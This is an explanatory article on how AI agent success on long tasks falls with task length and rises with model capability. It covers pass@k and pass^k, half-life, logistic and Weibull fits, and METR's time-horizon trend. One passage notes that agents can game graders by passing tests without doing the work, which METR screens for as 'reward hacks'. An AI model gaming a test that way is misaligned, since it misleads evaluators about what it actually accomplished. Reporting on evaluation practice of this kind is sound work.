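# How success rates on long AI agent tasks depend on model capability and vary between runs

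## What does a success rate on a long agent task measure?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model outputs an action, such as a command to run or a file to edit. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result, which the model reads before outputting its next action. The loop ends when the model submits its work or uses up a budget. Researchers test agents on tasks that would take a person from a few seconds to several weeks, and they usually summarize the results as the percentage of tasks the agent completed. This percentage tends to fall as tasks get longer and rise as models improve. It also varies by chance, because the same agent can finish a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

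The *scaffold* is the software around the model that supplies the tools, manages how much of the history the model sees, and runs the loop. A *run* is one complete attempt by one agent at one task. A *long-horizon task* is a single connected piece of work with many steps that depend on one another, and this dependence matters more than the amount of work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Debugging a complex system is a long task when each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier fixes.

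### One task, from instructions to verdict

The research group Epoch AI built the *MirrorCode* benchmark with METR. In each task, the agent has to rewrite an existing program without seeing its source code. One target program is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands.

The agent starts in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. It has the program's documentation, some example test inputs, and a copy of the original program that it can run but cannot read. It can run a command on the original, look at the output, write code to produce the same output, and check whether the two match. According to Epoch AI, the scaffold provides a command line, a text editor, a tool that scores the code against the visible tests, and a tool for submitting the finished work. When the conversation gets too long for the model to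 take in at once, the scaffold condenses it so the run can continue. On its public leaderboard, Epoch AI allows each run up to seven days and 10 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 worked on gotree for 14 hours at a cost of $251. Epoch AI believes that a human engineer without AI help would need 2 to 17 weeks for the same task.

The automatic grader then copies the agent's code to a separate sandbox that does not contain the original program, runs the tests, and compares the outputs character by character. On average, about a third of a program's tests are new to the agent, so it cannot pass by memorizing answers. To succeed, it must pass every test. The best AI versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only an edge case in a niche command for editing date annotations. Epoch AI calls this result near-perfect, which seems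 fair, and even describes the task as solved in its main text. Under the benchmark's rule, however, the result counts as a failure when the success rate is calculated.

Other benchmarks are built similarly. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes Terminal-Bench, whose 89 tasks each consist of an instruction, a container to work in, a set of tests, and a reference solution that demonstrates one valid approach. Benchmark designers choose where to set the pass mark. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR study behind much of this field, converted continuous scores on some tasks to pass or fail, using a threshold that represented human performance. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) kept the strict verdict but also gave partial credit by splitting each of 396 tasks into three to six weighted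 subtasks. A grader can also wrongly pass an agent that finds a way to pass the tests without doing the work. METR screens its runs for such "reward hacks", and human reviewers decide which runs to re-score.

A success rate also measures the model and the scaffold together. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) gave the coding model Devstral-2 the same 500 software issues under two scaffolds. The model resolved 63.5% with one and 34.9% with the other. A gap that large supports their definition of an agent as a model-scaffold pair.

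### Hours, steps and tokens

Studies measure task length in human time, agent steps, or tokens. "Task length" without a qualifier usually means human time, which is how long a skilled person takes to complete the task.

To measure how long a task takes people, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt it, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, an average that a few very slow people do not raise much. An advantage of using human time is that it does not depend on any AI model. However, it describes the difficulty of the task, not the time an agent spends on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

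A task's measured length depends on which human is timed. Kwa and colleagues took a handful of real issues from one of METR's own code repositories and found that outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. METR's task lengths therefore reflect how long a competent newcomer would take. They also leave out failed attempts, which probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are, since often fewer than half of the human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded.

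The longest tasks often have no measured human time. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, it had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Errors in task length affect METR's headline figure, the time horizon, which is the task length at which a model should succeed half the time. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

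Tasks that take people the same amount of time can take an agent quite different numbers of steps. Khanal and colleagues found that some document-processing tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes need only 4 to 8 tool calls from an agent, while software tasks of the same human length need 15 to 25. A plausible reason is that people spend most of that time reading, while an agent can load a whole document in one call. Difficulty for AI also doesn't rise evenly with human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises steadily for longer ones.

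These are reasons to measure a task's length in steps, but the number of steps depends on the agent. One agent may write a program in a single action while another takes ten. Khanal and colleagues instead estimate the number of tool calls in a correct solution, which depends on the task rather than the agent but requires some guesswork.

Tokens are the natural unit for costs and budgets. The 60,000 runs that Bjarnason and colleagues collected used 25.58 billion tokens and 1.88 million tool calls, or roughly 426,000 tokens and 31 calls per run. Tokens are a poor measure of difficulty, however. A wordy model uses more of them for the same work. Searching a 10-million-word text for a few facts also uses an enormous number of tokens, but the task isn't long in METR's sense because many agents could search separate parts at once.

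### Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an agent attempts each task several times, and the grader marks each run as a pass or a fail. There are three common ways to summarize the results.

- **pass@1** is the probability that a single run succeeds, averaged over the tasks.
- **pass@k** is the probability that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks.
- **pass^k** is the probability that all k runs at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks.

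With k = 1, pass@k and pass^k are the same number. As k grows, pass@k rises or stays level, while pass^k falls or stays level. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes pass@k as measuring whether retries can rescue a task and pass^k as measuring whether success is reproducible. Pass@k suits work where somebody can easily pick out the good attempt and discard the rest, while pass^k suits work where every attempt has consequences, such as handling customers' refunds. On long tasks, retries can also be expensive and slow. A single run at one of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days.

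Pass@k and pass^k are easy to confuse. Khanal and colleagues report in their introduction that GPT-4o reached 61% pass@1 but only 25% "pass@8" on the retail tasks of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The 25% must be pass^8, the chance that all eight attempts succeed, because the chance that at least one of eight succeeds (pass@8) cannot be lower than the chance that a single attempt does. Their own explanation of the figure confirms this.

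To estimate these quantities, take a task with m runs, of which c succeeded. The estimate of pass@1 for that task is simply c/m. For the other two, imagine drawing k of the m runs at random without putting any back. Write C(a, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from a, which is zero when a is smaller than k. Then, as Bjarnason and colleagues set out:

pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)]

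pass^k = average over tasks of [C(c, k) / C(m, k)]

The first fraction is the share of possible draws that contain only failures, and the second is the share that contain only successes. Raising c/m to the power k instead gives estimates of pass^k that are too high on average, because it can count the same successful run more than once. The formulas also need at least k runs per task, so they cannot estimate pass^5 from a benchmark with three runs per task, such as the MirrorCode leaderboard.

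Take four tasks with ten runs each and k = 2. Ten runs contain 45 possible pairs.

| Task | Successes in 10 runs | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 8 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| D | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.41 |

For task B, 28 of the 45 pairs consist of two successes, so pass^2 is 28/45, or 0.62. Only one pair consists of two failures, so pass@2 is 44/45, or 0.98. Task C has the reverse counts, with one pair of successes and 28 pairs of failures.

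The agent's pass@1 is 50%, but it does not have a 50% success rate on any of the four tasks. Part of the variation in its results is *between tasks*, because it is very good at A and very bad at D. The rest is *within tasks*, because on B and C the same agent with the same instructions sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The total variance of the outcomes is the sum of these two parts, and pass@1 does not show how much each contributes. An agent that succeeded in five of ten runs on every task would also have a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@2 would be 78% and its pass^2 only 22%. If it always succeeded on two tasks and never on the other two, all three measures would be 50%, and paying for retries would not improve its results.

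The τ-bench results show the same thing in real data. If GPT-4o had had a 61% chance of success on every retail task, independently each time, it would have succeeded in all eight attempts on about 2% of them. It did so on 25%, so its chances must have differed widely from task to task.

Milletarì and Kundu point out that some of the apparent difference between tasks is luck. An agent with a true success probability of 20% on task D would still fail all ten runs about 11% of the time, so tasks C and D may be equally hard.

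### What "more capable" can mean

Measuring how success depends on capability requires a measure of capability, preferably one that does not come from the same tasks. Parameter count, the number of adjustable values in a model, is the easiest to look up when developers publish it. Khanal and colleagues tested ten models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters and labelled them small, medium, large and very large. But size is at best a rough guide to capability. On their tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters succeeded about 60% of the time, while a Llama model with 70 billion parameters succeeded less than 40% of the time.

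Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It reflects both the model's size and the amount of training data, and forecasters have used it to predict benchmark scores. However, many developers do not disclose it, and it doesn't capture gains from better training methods. Kwa and colleagues instead plot models by release date, the day the developer first announced each one. These dates are public and exact, but many things improve between releases, so a trend over time cannot show which improvements caused it.

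The remaining option is a general index built from many benchmarks. Like the statistical methods used for school exams, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model from the whole table of scores. Such an index comes closest to measuring what people usually mean by capability. But if it includes long agent tasks, its correlation with success on those tasks is partly circular.

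## How does success fall as tasks get longer?

The simplest model of a long task is a chain of n steps, all of which the agent has to get right. Let s be the per-step success rate, the probability that the agent gets a step right given that it got all the earlier ones right. If s is the same at every step, the agent completes two steps with probability s × s, three with probability s × s × s, and the whole task with probability

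P(n) = s^n

Even when the per-step success rate s is high, the chance of completing the whole task falls quickly as the number of steps grows. An agent with s = 0.99 completes 10-step tasks 90% of the time, 100-step tasks 37% of the time, and 1,000-step tasks about once in 23,000 attempts.

If an agent completes each step correctly with probability s, its success rate falls to a chosen level p after n = ln(p) / ln(s) steps. For s = 0.99, success falls to 50% at 69 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by assuming that s stays constant throughout the task and that the agent never repairs a mistake. They do not expect either assumption to hold exactly.

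### The half-life model

The same model works in human time. Suppose each step takes a person d minutes. A task of t minutes then has t/d steps, and the agent completes it with probability s^(t/d). If h is the task length at which this probability equals one half, the formula becomes

P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The step length d has dropped out, so it makes no difference whether one divides an hour's work into sixty steps or six.

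In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) proposed this curve as an explanation of METR's results. He borrowed it from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the *hazard rate*, the chance that something that has not yet failed will fail in the next moment. A radioactive atom has a constant hazard rate, which gives it a half-life. If an agent's hazard rate is also constant, with time measured in human working time, then its half-life h is also its 50% time horizon.

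Doubling the length of a task then squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is how Ord explains why an agent with a one-day time horizon can't complete a two-day task just by doing a day's work twice.

To find the horizon for any other success rate p, set P(t) = p and solve:

t = h × log₂(1/p)

For p = 0.8 this gives 0.32h, and for p = 0.99 it gives 0.0145h, or about one seventieth of the half-life. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would reach 80% reliability on 19-minute tasks and 99% on 52-second tasks. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the task length by about ten.

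The half-life model predicts that a model's 80% horizon will be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. Ord compared this with METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The ratio is 0.25, and he judged the gap to be within the margin of error. He was probably right for that one model, but the revised paper by Kwa and colleagues puts 80% horizons at a quarter to a sixth of 50% horizons across models. Noise is not a good explanation for the gap because these ratios are all below the prediction.

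Ord favored the curve mainly because it was simple. By eye, it fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one free parameter instead of two. He also took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. He described the constant failure rate as only roughly true and called for a formal statistical test. He also noted that people did not follow it. Their success rate in METR's data was about 50% at an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was still above 20%.

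### Recovery, lingering errors and mixed tasks

An error ends a run only if the agent fails to repair it. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents recovered without help from 66 of 201 errors on web tasks, taking a median of two steps. Weaker models recover less. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B later fixed about 19% of its wrong steps on two tool-use benchmarks, according to a stronger model that judged the transcripts. It corrected every error in only 14% of the runs that contained one. Recovery also seems to improve between model generations. When Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed runs, they attributed 12 of 31 GPT-4 failures to repeating an action that had already failed, but only 2 of 32 failures by the later model o1.

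Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps and repairs a third of its errors. Only 0.67% of steps then end the run, so the agent completes 51% of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% if it repaired none. Raising the share of error-free steps to the power n therefore underestimates its success rate on n-step tasks. The curve is still exponential, but its half-life grows from 69 steps to 104, so success halves with every 104 steps added to the task. Recovery changes the curve's shape only if errors become easier or harder to repair as the run goes on.

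Later steps in a task may well be harder than earlier ones, because errors make further errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns. The researchers then rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen proportion of wrong answers. The higher the proportion, the lower the accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was also somewhat below its starting level when the history contained no errors, so the long context lowered accuracy by itself. Models that reason at length before answering were not affected by the planted mistakes.

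*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in agents that use tools. In repeated runs of the Toolathlon benchmark, a call off the expected path was associated with a 22.7-point rise in deviation at the next call, after controlling for the model and the task. This would not matter under the strict s^n model, where a run fails at its first error. On real tasks, an agent can sometimes recover from an error, and doing worse right after one makes recovery harder.

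A third departure can occur even if the agent doesn't change, because benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. Success on such a mixture falls more slowly than any single rate predicts. For example, half the tasks in a pool might have s = 0.999 and the other half s = 0.98. The last column of the table shows a single rate, s = 0.9935, chosen to match the pool's success rate at 100 steps.

| Steps | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Whole pool | Single rate |
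|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 82% | 90% | 94% |
| 100 | 90% | 13% | 52% | 52% |
| 400 | 67% | 0.03% | 34% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0% | 18% | 0.1% |

At 400 steps the agent succeeds on 34% of the pool, nearly five times the 7% that the single rate predicts. By then the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks, and success on the remaining easy tasks falls slowly. On short tasks, the single rate predicts too much success.

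Each task in the pool has a constant failure rate, but the pool's overall chance of failure at the next step starts at about 1%, drops to 0.34% by step 100, and approaches 0.1% by step 400. Somebody who saw only the pooled figures would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on.

Because tasks vary in difficulty, the phrase "80% horizon" is also ambiguous. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* separates the length at which an agent has an 80% chance of success on a typical task from the length at which it averages 80% over all tasks of that length. The averaged horizon is shorter, by about a factor of ten in that analysis, because hard tasks lower the average more than easy tasks raise it. At 50%, the two definitions give the same horizon.

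### Three curves through the same data

METR does not fit a half-life. It fits a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of task length:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is again the 50% horizon, and the slope β controls how sharply success falls around it. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). With β = 1, that is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and a smaller β makes it even shorter.

METR chose this curve by analogy with the statistics of school exams. Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord, derives the same curve from the idea that a longer task is harder because it is more likely to contain one very hard subtask. In this account, the task gets one random number for each subtask, and the model gets a set of random numbers whose size reflects its ability. The model succeeds if the highest number is one of its own. If the model has M numbers and the task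 has T, the probability of success is M / (M + T), which is the logistic curve with β = 1.

Hilton then checked METR's fitted slopes (β), which ranged from 0.71 to 1.13 for the language models, with most between 0.75 and 1, and was 0.56 for people. That is reasonably close for a model with no adjustable slope. Errors in the measured task lengths would also flatten the fitted curves and push β below 1. But Hilton acknowledges that an agent can fail on a subtask that isn't the hardest one. Ord replied that it would be more natural to give each subtask its own success probability and multiply them. He called his own constant rate a first approximation and expected something better to beat it.

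A third candidate keeps Ord's survival framing but lets the hazard rate change. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool in medical statistics:

P(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

When κ = 1, this is the half-life curve. The hazard rate falls with time when κ is below 1 and rises when κ is above 1. The table below compares the three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, using a κ typical of Hamilton's results.

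| Task length | Half-life | Logistic, β = 1 | Weibull, κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 91% | 84% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 80% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 9% | 6% |
| *99% horizon* | *52 seconds* | *36 seconds* | *3 seconds* |

The half-life curve predicts by far the lowest success rates on tasks well beyond the horizon. It is hard to tell whether the logistic or the Weibull curve fits better. Hamilton found that the logistic fitted better for seven of 14 language models and the Weibull for the other seven. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tested more curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on that family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, with the Weibull and most other logistic versions close behind.

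The flatness of the fitted curves is partly an artefact. A steep logistic curve implies near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the whole curve shallower. When METR edited Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, despite the better record, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. Errors in estimated task lengths also flatten the curves. METR estimates that a researcher's guess of a task's length is within a factor of four of the truth only 80% of the time.

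Predictions of how long a task AI agents can complete very reliably are close to guesswork. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord notes that the 99% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time, is one twentieth as long under the fitted Weibull curves as under the logistic curves, and that the data cannot show which is right.

### Does the failure rate fall during a task?

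Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and 0.37 for people. He took this as a sign that agents become less likely to fail the longer they have worked without failing, and that this effect is much stronger in people. κ showed no correlation with model size, so larger models seemed to make fewer errors, but their chance of failing did not seem to drop any faster during a task. Ord withdrew his constant-rate hypothesis in the February 2026 essay, mainly because κ was significantly below 1 for every model.

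It would be wrong to infer that from these fits, however, as the pool of easy and hard tasks has already shown.

 

Ord himself had noted in a footnote to his 2025 essay that if some tasks are harder per minute than others, the hazard rate will appear to decline in the average curve even when it is constant within every task.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) expands this footnote and contains a proof that any logistic curve with β of 1 or less can come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant failure rate, or equally from tasks whose failure rates rise. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant failure rate, varied the difficulty between tasks, and fitted a Weibull curve to the results. The fitted κ was 0.53, lower than Hamilton's figures for the best models.

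Repeated runs of the same task can show whether the failure rate changes during a task. Two runs of a one-hour task give the agent two hours in total in which it can fail. If the failure rate is constant within each task, the chance that both runs succeed (pass^2) should equal the chance that a single run of a two-hour task succeeds. If the rate falls as a task goes on, the second hour of a two-hour task is safer than the first, so the single task that matches pass^2 is longer than two hours. If the rate rises, the matching task is shorter than two hours.

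Zhao applied this test to METR's runs. In the newer of METR's two data releases, the match for the median frontier model came at about 1.4 times the original length, which suggests a rising rate. None of the main analyses gave a confidence interval entirely within the range that indicates a falling rate. But the evidence for a rise is weaker than the evidence against a clear fall. When Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times, the results for all ten frontier models in that release were compatible with a constant rate.

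The test also assumes that a model does equally well on the first steps of a task however long the whole task is. Zhao checked this on chains of small calculations, each of which used the previous result, with numbers from two lists in the prompt. Qwen3-8B attempted each of 100 chains eight times at 24 steps and eight times at 48, with the same first 24 steps in both versions. It got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 when they were the first half of the longer one. The drop was larger for gpt-oss-20b, at 31.5 percentage points on the first 48 steps when the task grew from 48 steps to 96.

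On Qwen3-8B, most of the loss came from the longer lists in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. These were calculations rather than agent tasks, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But if the length of an agent task also makes its early steps harder, METR's pass-or-fail results cannot separate that from a failure rate that rises during the run. Zhao's remedy, which is easy for benchmark designers to adopt, is to record whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints, on tasks that share the same opening steps.

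### Experiments that vary length directly

METR's long and short tasks are different tasks. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) instead built longer versions of tasks that agents could already do. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating-system commands, databases and simulated robot arms. They lengthened tasks either by inserting steps the agent could not skip or by joining several tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 runs from GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models.

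The robot results are the most detailed. The model received the positions of three coloured cubes and four actions: go home, move a gripper, grasp and release. It wrote out a complete plan, the simulator carried it out, and a person judged the result. The table gives success rates for tasks of four increasing lengths. The prediction rows assume that each increase in length adds one subtask as hard as the shortest task.

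| | Shortest | Second | Third | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 93% | 41% | 26% | 7% |
| *Constant-rate prediction* | *93%* | *86%* | *79%* | *74%* |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 96% | 26% | 11% | 4% |
| *Constant-rate prediction* | *96%* | *93%* | *89%* | *86%* |

Success fell much faster than the shortest tasks would suggest. A likely reason is that joining subtasks creates new ways to fail. In one published failure, the plan had the right arm pick up a cube and then try to grasp a second one without putting the first down, which cannot happen in a task with only one cube. The model also wrote its whole plan in advance, so it had no chance to see an error and recover. That cannot explain why the results fell below the prediction, though, because s^n already assumes no recovery.

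The robot percentages are all multiples of 1/27, which suggests 27 attempts at each length. If so, one model succeeded twice on the longest tasks and the other once, a difference too small to tell them apart. The steep fall in success as tasks get longer is far too large to be chance. For the web and operating-system tasks, the researchers started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a baseline run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so part of the first drop would have appeared even if the tasks had stayed the same length.

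Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, used simpler tasks and more lengths. The study analysed 10,664 runs by nine models, most of them released in 2024, so its success rates are well behind current models. Three of its task structures feed the agent a series of operations:

- **Refchain** asks the agent to follow one variable through a series of assignments, among distractions, and report its final value.
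- **Ledger** asks it to keep several account balances up to date and report one of them.
- **Cipher** asks it to apply a sequence of edits to a short string of text.

Success fell most slowly on refchain, faster on ledger and fastest on cipher. According to Mittal, this is because one wrong edit in cipher spoils everything after it, while an error in one ledger account may not affect the balance the agent has to report. The risk of failure over a given number of steps can therefore vary greatly with how much each step relies on earlier ones.

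For each model on each task structure, Mittal compared how well a geometric curve (the s^n model), a straight line and a sudden drop fitted the results. The geometric curve fitted best in 28 of 36 cases. This is decent support for s^n on artificial tasks whose steps are all of the same kind and whose difficulty varies little.

A constant success rate per step fits less well on the study's fourth structure, the only one in which the agent chooses its own actions. The agent must follow a hidden chain of nodes, inspecting each one to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time at 2 and 4 steps, 87% of the time at 8, and 13% at 16. A constant rate would turn 87% at 8 steps into 76% at 16. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 67% at 8 steps to zero at 16, where a constant rate predicts 45%. Each score appears to come from 15 runs, so any one of them could be off by 20 points or more, but gaps of 63 and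 45 points are hard to explain by chance.

Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and interprets this as a rising hazard rate. But these averages appear to include steps taken after a run's first error, so the drop may only reflect earlier errors carrying forward. The study's projections for real benchmarks also don't follow from its stated formula. Mittal gives an average per-step reliability of 0.61 and projects 42% success at 8 steps, but 0.61^8 is about 2%.

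Mittal also tested whether success falls because of the number of steps or the length of the text. Success fell faster when the agent could see less of its history, and Mittal concluded that the number of steps is the cause. That conclusion is too strong, because shortening the history also removed the agent's own earlier work, which it may have needed. A shorter history helped in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, where the agent needed only the latest total and dropping old turns also removed old mistakes.

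## How does success on long tasks rise with model capability?

The best-known measure of how success on long tasks improves from one model to the next is METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. Kwa and colleagues calculated it for models released since 2019 and found that it rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025.

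### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues started the calculation with 170 tasks of very different lengths. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, take a person a few seconds. A mid-length task, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, takes about 9 minutes. One of the longest, making a trading program run 30 times faster on a graphics processor, takes about 8 hours. The researchers wrote 66 of the tasks, each taking a person 30 seconds or less, because models from before 2023 fail nearly all longer tasks.

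Each task then needs a human time, which is how long a skilled person takes to complete it. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 attempts by skilled professionals, totalling 2,529 hours. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the very short tasks, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at the rest. The human times come from the successful attempts, except for 21 tasks whose times the researchers had to estimate.

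To test a model, METR combines it with a scaffold to make an agent, tries the agent on a small set of development tasks, and fixes any spurious failures before moving on to the main set. METR now runs the agent six independent times on each task, compared with about eight in the original study. Each run has token and time limits and counts as either a pass or a fail.

The last step is to fit the logistic curve by finding the 50% horizon h and the slope β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. METR gives similar tasks less weight in the fit. Each task is weighted by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so four variants of one puzzle together count as two tasks.

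This example of a fit uses invented numbers. An agent attempts ten tasks at each of five lengths and runs each task six times, which makes 60 runs per length. Each length is about four times the previous one.

| Task length | Successes in 60 runs | Success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 56 | 93% | 90% |
| 15 minutes | 40 | 67% | 75% |
| 1 hour | 32 | 53% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 18 | 30% | 25% |
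| 16 hours | 4 | 7% | 10% |

The best fit is h = 60 minutes and β = 0.79. With that slope, making a task four times as long divides the odds of success by three. The fitted odds are 9 to 1 at 4 minutes, 3 to 1 at 15 minutes, even at an hour, and so on down. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which the curve reaches between the first two lengths:

80% horizon = 60 × (1/4)^(1/0.79) ≈ 10 minutes

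The curve misses the 15-minute tasks by eight points because a curve set by two numbers cannot match every bump in the data. For the same reason, an agent's 80% horizon can fall when the agent improves. Suppose it improves only on the 16-hour tasks, and now always solves two that it used to fail every time, which adds 12 successes and no new failures. A new fit puts the 50% horizon at 86 minutes, but the 80% horizon falls from 10 minutes to 8, because the extra successes on long tasks flatten the whole curve. A note for METR by one of the original study's main authors warned of this effect. The 80% horizon is therefore not a separate measurement of reliability, and small changes in it mean little.

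METR computes a confidence interval by refitting the curve thousands of times on resampled data, each time redrawing the task families, then the tasks within them, then the runs. The interval therefore mostly reflects which tasks happened to be in the suite. An unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon together, so Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend across models than in any single model's horizon.

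### The trend since 2019

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against the model's release date and fitted a straight line. A straight line on this plot means exponential growth, and the horizon doubled every 207 days (about seven months), with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate. There were already signs that growth was speeding up. The newest model, o3, was well above the line, and fitting only the 2024 models gave a doubling time of 143 days.

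METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision, used an enlarged suite of 228 tasks. The long-run trend barely changed, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the three earliest models, but the recent trend got steeper. For models released since 2023, the time horizon's doubling time was 131 days, compared with 165 on the old tasks. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days, compared with 109.

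Part of that steepening came from the change in tasks. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Older models did worse on the new suite and newer ones did better, with GPT-5's estimated horizon rising by 55%. Between the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4, the horizon rose from 5.4 to 8.5 minutes on the old suite, but only from 3.5 to 3.6 minutes on the new one.

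The speed-up itself is probably real, since it shows up elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of capability clearly accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Developers train these models, largely by rewarding correct answers, to work through a problem at length before replying. Epoch AI adds that its measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and that progress on harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much.

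The latest figures come from METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
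| Kwa and colleagues | since 2019 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Kinniment and colleagues | latest update | about 110 days | 10 times |

The last two rows don't establish a slowdown, because the tasks changed again and the difference between 89 and 110 days is about as large as the difference the January change of tasks made by itself. The new suite also contains more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. Progress on such work is harder to plot because nobody has a pass mark a computer can apply.

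Forecasters have had trouble predicting the pace of progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January guess that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, after a strong result from Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra's guess was over 100 hours. November's 27-hour horizon looks much closer to the first guess, but METR measured it on harder tasks than Cotra had in mind, so it is still unclear which guess was better.

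On the logistic curve, each doubling of the horizon h multiplies the odds of success on any task by 2^β. With a typical β of 0.8, the odds rise by a factor of 1.74, so the success rate less than doubles. The table shows the effect on an agent's success rate on 8-hour tasks.

| 50% horizon | Success on 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 16% |
| 2 hours | 25% |
| 4 hours | 36% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 64% |
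| 32 hours | 75% |
| 64 hours | 84% |

Each doubling of the horizon adds between 9 and 14 percentage points to the success rate. Going from 16% to 84% takes six doublings, or three and a half years at the pace of 2019 to 2025 and a bit under two years at the pace in the November update. So the horizon can grow exponentially while the success rate on any given kind of task rises slowly and fairly steadily.

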